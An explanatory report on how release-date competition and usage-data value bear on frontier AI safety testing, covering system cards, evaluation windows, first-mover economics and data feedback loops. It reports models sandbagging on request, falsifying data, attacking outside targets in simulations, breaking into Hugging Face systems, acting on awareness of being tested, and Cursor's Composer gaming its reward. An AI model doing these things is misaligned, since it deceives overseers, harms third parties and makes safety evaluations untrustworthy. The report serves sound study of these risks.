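# How the race to release first and the value of user data affect AI safety testing before release

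## What happens before a model is released

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release, test each new model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the public can use it. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Pre-release testing means all safety evaluation of a model and its safeguards before anyone outside the company, apart from testers, can use it. This takes time, and a model still in testing earns nothing while rivals continue to sell theirs. The large developers also keep a safety framework, a written policy on which abilities require which safeguards before training or release continues.

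### From a trained model to a public one

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks and published a long account of the tests.

Training produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and the developer keeps adjusting the later ones. Testers usually start on a near-final version, because waiting for the last one would lengthen the schedule. The developer's own staff are normally the first users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had to pass alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts in line with what its users and developers want, and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

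OpenAI next tests for three dangerous abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. In each, a model can reach a level OpenAI calls High or a higher one it calls Critical. Some tests are sets of questions with a threshold score. On virology troubleshooting questions, OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. Other tests are closer to field trials. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without further guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and chemistry, below High for AI research, and Critical for cyberattack, the first of its models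 to reach that level.

A model can also cause harm without being asked to, so the company tests how it behaves as well as what it can do. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguards need their own tests. They include the model's training to refuse certain requests, separate programs that watch conversations and block some answers, and limits on suspicious accounts. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra a mix of harmful and harmless biology requests. With its safeguards on, the model refused 83% of those it should have refused and allowed 95% of the harmless ones. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that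 get round its refusals. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used about 200,000 chip-hours of computing. The automated red-teaming found new jailbreaks, and the company added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

SecureBio and those four firms are external evaluators, private or government bodies outside the company that test its models. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also examined Astra.

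Developers report the results of their safety tests in a system card, which they publish with the model. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release and has revised it several times since. On 22 September, for instance, OpenAI corrected the scores on a set of health tests because it had run them with the wrong configuration.

### Who decides

OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release Astra. Before leadership decides, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group then judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to go ahead, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee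 oversees the decision. External evaluators contribute evidence but do not make the decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that another version of the framework was on the way, but Astra's release still followed this order of advice and then decision.

The framework forbids release at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The second rule affected Astra's schedule. During a cyber evaluation, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a larger training run for future versions of Astra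 until 28 August. The same post announced that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical and had concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release. A new round of red-teaming was still under way that day, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September.

A developer can restrict access to a model rather than release it to everyone or withhold it entirely. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the jump in its capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In November it released one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

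Much of the risk assessment before release rests on judgement, even where a framework names thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of Anthropic's system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that marginal calls about risk levels are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes". The testers gather a lot of data, and then somebody decides whether the new numbers are high enough. He thought most of the decisions were good, but disputed one. When a framework leaves this much room for judgement, the people applying it can be more or less patient.

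### What adequate testing requires

Testing is adequate if it is thorough enough to find the serious problems it looks for, is done on the model that is released, and can delay the release. This depends on five things: time, coverage, the version tested, the testers' independence, and the power to delay.

Time is the easiest to measure. The testing window runs from the day testers get a near-final model to the day of release, though they may have access for fewer days than that. Apollo had three days with Astra. UK AISI noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. Whether that is short depends on what the testers want to find out.

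Coverage means the range of dangers and situations tested. External evaluators often examine only a small part of that range. METR (2026) assessed how far Claude Opus 5.5 might accelerate AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to judge the model's alignment or verify that Anthropic had kept to any threshold in its policies. The choice of situation also matters, as Astra looked safer in OpenAI's test than in UK AISI's. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets around very hard hacking tasks, and Astra attacked none of them. UK AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It still went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected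 that the environment was a simulation, so how it would act in a real one is unknown.

The version tested should be the one the public gets. METR (2026) dates its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and elsewhere labels the snapshot it used "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on 9 November, nearly seven weeks later. An early snapshot can give a fair first idea of a model's abilities, but further training may change both what it can do and how it behaves. Safeguards are part of the version too. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but a test of Fable's safeguards would reveal little about what a user can get from Mythos.

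An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access, for facts and for the wording of what it publishes. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of its summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on the final version. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

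Finally, someone must be able to delay the release when the findings warrant it. If the launch date is fixed, a company can test for months and change nothing. Astra shows that OpenAI's leaders have this power and that the company has used it, but also that the same leaders are responsible for revenue.

### Why danger is easier to show than safety

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, as when Astra broke into the browser. But some apparent successes are false alarms. Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking skill, and OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the published flaws. To check, the company built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did well on that test too, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process.

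A clean result is much weaker evidence, partly because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. In one Apollo test, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. A tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data, (1 − 0.0017)^100, and would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100, which is high for a product with millions of users. These limits apply to the released product only if the test resembles real use.

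Test results also depend on the tester's skill. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that nobody found the right way to draw it out, so OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. The tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from them. It would have had to develop more hard tasks first, which again takes time.

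Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped something it did. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes behaviour. Apollo had the same problem with Astra, which voiced such awareness in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

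A model might also hide an ability on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this, its score fell from 85% to 69%. A monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment is not evidence that Astra would do this unasked, but it does make a low score somewhat less reassuring than it used to be.

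Safety testing that stops early tends to miss problems and leave a record that looks much like a safe model's, which matters when a company is choosing a release date.

### How the release date bears on testing

Commercial pressure affects testing mainly through the release date. An earlier date can shorten the testing window, narrow the coverage, and leave testers with an earlier version of the model. It can also make outsiders rely more on what the developer tells them and make any delay they ask for more expensive. These effects aren't inevitable, because a developer in a hurry could start testing sooner, hire more testers, or automate more of the work, as OpenAI has done with red-teaming. The question is whether the commercial reasons to release early make testing less adequate in practice, and through which of the five parts.

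Two of those reasons go beyond the extra days of sales. One is that a developer that releases before its rivals may win customers who stay, a lasting gain known as a first-mover advantage. The other is usage data, the records of how people use a released model, including their prompts, their ratings, the answers they accept or reject, and the failures they run into. If more users provide more data, more data improves the product, and a better product attracts more users, the developer has a data feedback loop, and a late start could set it back by more than the days it lost. The cost of delay is what a developer loses in revenue, market position and usage data by releasing one week later.

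## What a developer gains by releasing first

A developer that releases a new model a week late loses a week of extra sales if its customers wait for it. If some of them sign up with a rival during that week and stay for two years, it loses two years of their payments. The developer has much more reason to rush when a delay could lose it customers for years than when it could lose only a week of sales.

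### Where a lasting lead can come from

The usual starting point is Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), which describes three sources of advantage: technology that rivals can't quickly match, scarce assets that the pioneer takes first, and the costs buyers face when they switch. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. In a 2012 review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they warned readers to be suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming a plausible mechanism.

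Followers have advantages too, since they can copy the pioneer, avoid its mistakes and let it pay to teach buyers what the product is for. Pioneers still often win a larger market share. Among American money market funds, for example, the first to offer a new type of fund had an average share of 29.2%, the second 19.2% and the third 5.7%. The evidence on profit is more mixed. One study that Lieberman and Montgomery cite found that pioneers were more profitable for 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

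Whether first movers appear to have an advantage also depends on how success is measured. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts a 1997 analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon, who found that studies using market share were far more likely to find an advantage for pioneers. When they excluded those studies and some others with questionable designs, the advantage disappeared. Most public figures on AI count users or usage, so they have the same weakness.

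Fast technical change is bad for pioneers, especially when buyers largely agree on which product is better. European mobile operators that led in 2G lost their advantages in both market share and profit when 3G arrived. New generations of frontier models come out every few months. The gain from being first also depends on whether a company is launching a new kind of product or the next version of a familiar one, and most release decisions today are about next versions.

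### ChatGPT's head start

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, while the company continued to work on the stronger GPT-4. Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that executives had told staff in mid-November to get a chatbot out in about two weeks. People he spoke to said some executives worried that a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready, and also hoped that user feedback would help them improve GPT-4. The worry about rivals therefore brought forward the release of an older model, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

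Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had kept it from most of the public. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that Google risked more damage to its reputation from wrong answers than a small startup did. Google nevertheless announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard's promotional material contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

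Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that some employees who tried Bard asked Google not to launch it. Bloomberg's sources said that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who made the decision. On either account, reviewers raised problems before the release but could not stop or delay it.

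ChatGPT has kept its early lead, at least in users. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. Google started later, but Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app, which replaced Bard, had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once or twice a month. Over roughly the same year, ChatGPT grew by up to half, from more than 800 million weekly users, so Gemini mostly grew alongside it.

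Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports a larger shift, estimated by the research firm Sensor Tower. ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell to 46.4% by the end of May 2026, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at about 10.3%. Mehta (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time*, described users as migrating between assistants. But the shares are closely proportional to the monthly user numbers in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026): more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. If Sensor Tower calculated the shares from those numbers, a person who uses two assistants is counted twice, so ChatGPT's share could fall even if no users left it.

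It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's lead comes from being early, because OpenAI also had the best models for a long time. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked which model scored highest on a combined index of benchmarks and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each stayed on top for roughly a year. A company with both a head start and a better product would probably have done well with either one alone. Lieberman and Montgomery describe this as a general problem in the research, because the skills that let a company be first may also be why it succeeds.

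### What keeps users and customers

The most obvious way a chatbot developer gains by releasing first is through users' habits. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of AI assistant users in late 2025, found that people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a rival. Habit may not explain all of this large gap, since someone who has already left one product may be harder to please.

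The same survey found that people used other products despite habit. Of 170 active users, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. Most people who had made Claude or Gemini their main assistant came from ChatGPT (11 of 14 for Claude and 18 of 21 for Gemini). The respondents came mainly from Reddit and professional networks, and nearly 80% used AI every day, so they probably try new products more readily than most people.

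A company's reputation can attract users or drive them away. ChatGPT is still the best-known name in the field, but Fortune reports that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February 2026 caused a spike in people uninstalling the app. Releasing early does little to protect a company from such a reaction. A flawed early release can itself damage a company's reputation, as Bard's telescope error did to Google's.

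Business customers have more practical reasons to stay. A company that builds software on a model has to write prompts, test the results and check the costs, then repeat much of that work for a new model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of requests to hosted open-weight models, found that older versions stayed in use after newer ones appeared, and suggested this kind of testing as a plausible reason. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but a single model still accounted for over 90% of use at most of those firms. They seemed to be trying alternatives rather than dividing their work. Most of the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so a firm could use several without leaving OpenAI.

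OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection, which makes switching about as easy as it can be. Even there, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8% of applications used two or more models in April 2026, the latest month of its data. People try several chatbots because opening another app takes a minute, but replacing the model inside a working product takes more effort.

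That effort doesn't protect a lead permanently. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, ran the survey. Large customers can also become competitors. The analyst Evans (2026) wrote in July that Microsoft was apparently starting to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own for some features in Excel and Outlook.

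Distribution is a scarce asset in Lieberman and Montgomery's sense, but in AI it often belongs to companies that released their models late. The American Bazaar attributes much of Gemini's momentum to its integration with Google's other products. Google had those products before ChatGPT existed, and a rival would not have gained access to them by releasing a model a week earlier. An early release would matter more if it won an exclusive contract or a default position on another company's devices.

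Investment and talent are harder to connect to release dates. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out, but the two companies had been partners since 2019, so the launch alone can't explain the deal. According to Evans, Apple stated in a lawsuit that more than 400 of its former engineers now work at OpenAI. That shows how well OpenAI can recruit, but it doesn't show whether releasing first helped. Employees who change companies may even shorten a developer's lead, because they take what they know with them.

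### How long a lead lasts

Leads have become shorter since GPT-4. According to Demirer and colleagues, the most-used model on OpenRouter now usually stays in first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models that December had existed in February. Evans wrote in July 2026 that the top labs overtake each other every month or two and that none has a sustainable lead.

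The lead in November 2026 was even shorter. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point jump equalled more than four months of ordinary progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic's lead was short despite the size of the jump because OpenAI had a comparable model almost ready.

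Competition also comes from cheaper models. *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) reports that the number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Some buyers no longer want the best model. The investor Tunguz says more of the startups he backs now choose smaller or open models by default.

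A brief lead might still be valuable if the customers it wins stay. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tested part of this by tracking daily use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. Each new model gained users quickly, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of rival models did not clearly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without obviously taking users from any of the models Fradkin compared it with. In these cases, a later release would mainly have kept existing customers on the company's older model or left new demand unmet for a while. Fradkin could not see use through ChatGPT's own app, and other changes at the time of each release may have affected the results.

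The strongest evidence for a lasting gain comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study by people at OpenRouter and an investment firm. It grouped users by the month they started using a model and measured how many were still using it later. Most groups soon left. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still active in their fifth month. Later groups stayed at much lower rates. The study attributes this to the models being the first to handle some task well enough to be useful, which led customers to build their systems around them.

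If this is right, the advantage goes to the first model that solves a customer's problem, which may not be the first one released. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no such loyal group, even at launch. Loyal users also don't always arrive as soon as a model is available. Gemini 2.5 Pro's most loyal group arrived about three months after Google first offered an experimental version in March. Early users may also be more committed people to begin with. A developer that releases a few weeks late could lose such customers if a rival solves their problem first, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

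A short lead can increase the pressure to release, even though it is worth less than a long one. Suppose a developer could release its model now, and a rival's is due in ten weeks. Delaying by one week would shorten the developer's lead by a tenth. If the rival's model were due in eight days, the same delay would eliminate almost all of the lead. The developer might reasonably hurry to protect those days of extra sales and attention, even if it expected no customers to stay for long.

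### Releases in the same week

AI developers often release models close together. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 the same day and began charging developers for access to its frontier models, according to the Tuck AI Brief (2026) from Dartmouth's business school. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 also came out that week (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #77*). Anthropic's Fable 5 had returned to the market on 1 July, after the US government lifted restrictions on it.

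OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI appear to have timed their releases against each other, but the dates alone can't establish that. OpenAI had first given GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, so that officials could have its abilities assessed. The newsletter codingwithroby dates that preview to 26 June, about two weeks before the public release, so the government's involvement helped to set the release date. Meta and SpaceXAI may have chosen the same week because of OpenAI, or because their models were ready.

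Clusters of releases also happen by chance when companies release often. If five developers each had a 10% chance of releasing an important model in any week, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would do so in a given week would be only about 0.9%. The chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 36%, so a few crowded weeks are weak evidence of coordination or rivalry.

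A better test would count releases over several years and compare the gaps between them with those expected if companies chose their dates independently. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, has suitable data. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, though GovAI collected the data to study how often models reach Europe late. The test would also have to separate major models from minor variants and allow for industry conferences, which give companies a shared reason to choose certain dates.

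OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, whose date Google had announced months earlier. The timing may have been a coincidence, but OpenAI could plausibly have wanted to draw attention away from Google. Timing a launch against a rival does not necessarily reduce testing, since a company might hold back a finished model until the best day for publicity. Testing suffers only if the chosen day comes before the tests are done, or if the company won't postpone the launch when the tests reveal a problem.

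### Why belief can move a release date

Being first is better only "in some circumstances", Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review. The best-documented advantage is ChatGPT's, which shows that a developer can launch a new kind of product months before its rivals and still have the most users years later. There is also reasonable evidence that some business customers stay with a model that solved their problem early. It is much less clear that releasing a few days or weeks ahead of a similar model brings a lasting gain, and the evidence on investment and talent doesn't isolate the effect of release order.

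Executives have to choose a release date without knowing whether theirs is one of those circumstances, and even a small suspicion that it is can weigh heavily. If a company thinks there is a 2% chance that a week's delay will cost it a year's revenue, the expected loss is about one week's revenue (0.02 × 52 = 1.04). Even if the delay would also cost a full week's sales, that suspicion would roughly double the expected cost. No study of market share is precise enough to rule out a 2% chance.

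Pricing offers some indirect evidence that developers expect today's users to be worth more later, either because those users stay or because their data improve the product. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that the way providers charge for their models suggests they care more about adoption and growth than about short-term profit, which would make sense if they have that expectation. Pricing doesn't show whether the expectation is correct.

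Experience may not correct a mistaken belief either. A company that releases early and does well can credit its timing, but it cannot see how it would have done if it had released a week later. If a company waits and then loses customers, it can blame the delay, even if a better or cheaper rival would have taken them anyway. Rivals' beliefs also matter, because a company that sees no value in being first may still expect others to hurry. According to Roose, OpenAI's executives thought in November 2022 that a competing chatbot might be about to appear, though they did not know this, and their staff had about two weeks to release ChatGPT.

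## What developers gain from usage data

When OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in 2022, its executives also hoped that user feedback would help them improve GPT-4. Developers still expect to get usage data from a release, and each extra week of testing delays that data and any feedback loop based on it. How much a developer loses by waiting depends on how soon additional records stop being useful and whether it could learn the same things without users.

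### What the records contain

Ratings are the simplest kind of usage data. A developer can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a reward model, a second program that scores new answers during training by predicting how people would rate them. Most people never rate anything, and those who do may reward flattery as readily as accuracy.

Accepted and rejected outputs are far more plentiful, because people produce them as they work. Cursor's AI code editor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, how Cursor trains it. Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score, or reward. In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it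 and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer bad ones.

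Coding agents also leave full records of their tasks: the request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran, the errors it met and the user's corrections. A developer can train a model on the successful records and turn the failed ones into new exercises or tests. Some failures also reveal safety problems that testers missed. Finally, only a developer with users can run an A/B test, which gives two versions of a model to different groups of users at random. This is the most direct way to find out whether a change helped.

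Developers could get some of this from simulation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on the responses of real users. Developers train agents like Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which work well because one computer can imitate another closely. The person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. A model can play the user, but the agent is then trained on that model's mistakes about what people want.

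Old records of human behaviour also don't show how people will respond to a new kind of product. In 2015 the founder of a start-up that made an AI scheduling assistant said he didn't fear Google, despite all its emails and calendars, because none of them contained a person negotiating a meeting with an AI agent. The first developer to release a new kind of product starts to collect records that don't exist anywhere else.

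### When a data lead lasts

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two competing companies that improve their products by learning from customers. In each period, customers compare the products by their value minus their price. A product's value is what it would offer without any customer data, plus what the company has added by learning from past customers. A company may sell below cost now because it can learn from the customers it wins and offer a better product later.

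Suppose the leader has already learned from customers for *N*<sub>L</sub> periods and its rival for *N*<sub>R</sub>, and let *f*(*N*) be the value that *N* periods of learning add. The leader's advantage is then

*A* = (1 − *δ*) Σ *δ*<sup>*j*</sup> [*f*<sub>L</sub>(*N*<sub>L</sub> + *j*) − *f*<sub>R</sub>(*N*<sub>R</sub> + *j*)], summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2, …

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight companies give to the next period compared with this one. The rival wins only if its product, without customer data, is better by at least *A*. The sum covers future periods as well as the present one, so a company with less data can still win if it has more left to learn or learns faster. Once either company wins, it learns more and keeps winning.

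The shape of *f* matters a lot. For example, learning might add at most 10 points of value to each of two products. Each month of data could close half the remaining gap to 10 for the first product, but add one point a month for the second until it reaches 10.

| Months of data | Early-flattening curve: value | Added by the latest month | Steady curve: value | Added by the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
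| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 9.84 | 0.16 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a rival with no data challenges a leader that has six months of it, and *δ* is 0.9 a month. On the early-flattening curve, the leader is 9.84 points ahead, but the rival can win if its product is 1.8 points better before either gains from usage data, because it would make up half the gap in its first month. On the steady curve, the leader is only 6 points ahead, but the rival needs an initial advantage of 3.2 points. If the rival has five months of data, it needs an initial advantage of 0.03 points on the early-flattening curve and 0.41 on the steady one. A month's lead for an established product is therefore worth about 14 times as much on the steady curve.

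Who benefits from the learning also matters. Across-user learning improves the product for everyone, as when data from each driver's phone improves the traffic forecasts in Google Maps. Within-user learning improves it only for the person who supplied the data. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's projects gives that user a reason to stay, but this memory doesn't attract new users. In the model, the winner earns less from within-user learning because customers expect to be harder to win back later and want a lower price now. When products have both kinds of learning, each person benefits from choosing the product that others are likely to choose, even if all the products are free.

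In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright list the conditions under which user data gives a company a lasting lead. The data must add a lot of value and keep adding it, must not go out of date quickly, and must be hard to replace with data from elsewhere. Rivals must also be unable to copy the improvements by looking at the product. Chatbots meet some of these conditions poorly. Rivals can see a chatbot's answers and imitate them. Records of one model's mistakes also lose value when its successor makes different ones, though records of what users ask for probably go out of date more slowly.

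Nobody outside the companies knows which curve frontier models follow, and one product may follow both. Data about common requests probably stops helping fairly soon. Rare situations take much longer to learn, but handling them well can be disproportionately valuable. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where the last fraction of a percent of accuracy is a matter of life and death. Rare failures also matter in long agent tasks. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes 37% of tasks without an error. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% without an error. A developer could therefore keep a lead in learning about rare failures after its lead in ordinary answers has disappeared.

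### A head start in simulation

A company that releases first gains a reputation as well as data, and researchers can rarely separate the two in real markets. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) separated them in simulations. Each of two companies had ten possible ways to serve its users and didn't know which was best. Users arrived one at a time and went to whichever company had served its last 100 users better on average. Each company learned only from the users it served. In the head-start experiments, one company served the first 200 users alone.

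The researchers then removed one advantage at a time. To test the effect of data alone, they let the first company keep what it had learned from its early users but left those users out of its reputation score. To test the effect of reputation alone, they kept the score and erased the data. The outcome depended on how well the companies learned. A "greedy" company always uses the option that looks best so far, while a better learner also tries uncertain options early on.

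In one set of simulated markets, two greedy companies that started together would each expect half of the users. A data advantage alone for the first company cut the second company's share to 33%, as did a reputation advantage alone. When the first company was a good learner and the second was greedy, the second's share was 15% with the data advantage and 34% with the reputation advantage. When both were good learners, the data advantage alone cut the second's share to about 1%. The small initial lead grew because the company with better service got nearly all the later users and their data.

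The effect is so strong in these simulations because every user goes to the better-rated company, however small the difference, which can leave the other company with almost no usage data to learn from. Real AI markets don't work this way. Most AI users in the survey by Awan and colleagues had tried at least two assistants, and Google can put Gemini in front of people who have never compared it with another assistant.

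Aridor and colleagues also tested markets where a tenth of users choose a company at random. In the same kind of market, with both companies starting together, a good learner facing a greedy rival had 43% of users after 2,000 arrivals and 76% after 10,000. Without the random users, its share stayed near 30% because it lost too many people during its early experiments to recover. A fairly small share of users who don't follow the ratings can be enough for a better developer to catch up.

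### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Most developers collect data for months and then train a new model with a new name. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor instead updates its Composer model in a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions into rewards. It adjusts all of the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high rewards more likely. It then runs the new version through tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

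Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model that the company is about to adjust. Data from an older version shows how people reacted to things the current one may no longer do. Even fresh data is noisy, so each step needs many interactions, and a company with few users could not run the loop at this pace.

Cursor measured the gains by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These improvements are useful for a company with many customers, but they are small compared with the jump between generations of frontier models. Cursor published no margins of error, and faster responses may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

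Composer also learned to game its reward. It often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer received no penalty for failing a task if it had made an invalid call. It began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It started asking users clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, so the change looked like good behaviour at first, but the rate of editing kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

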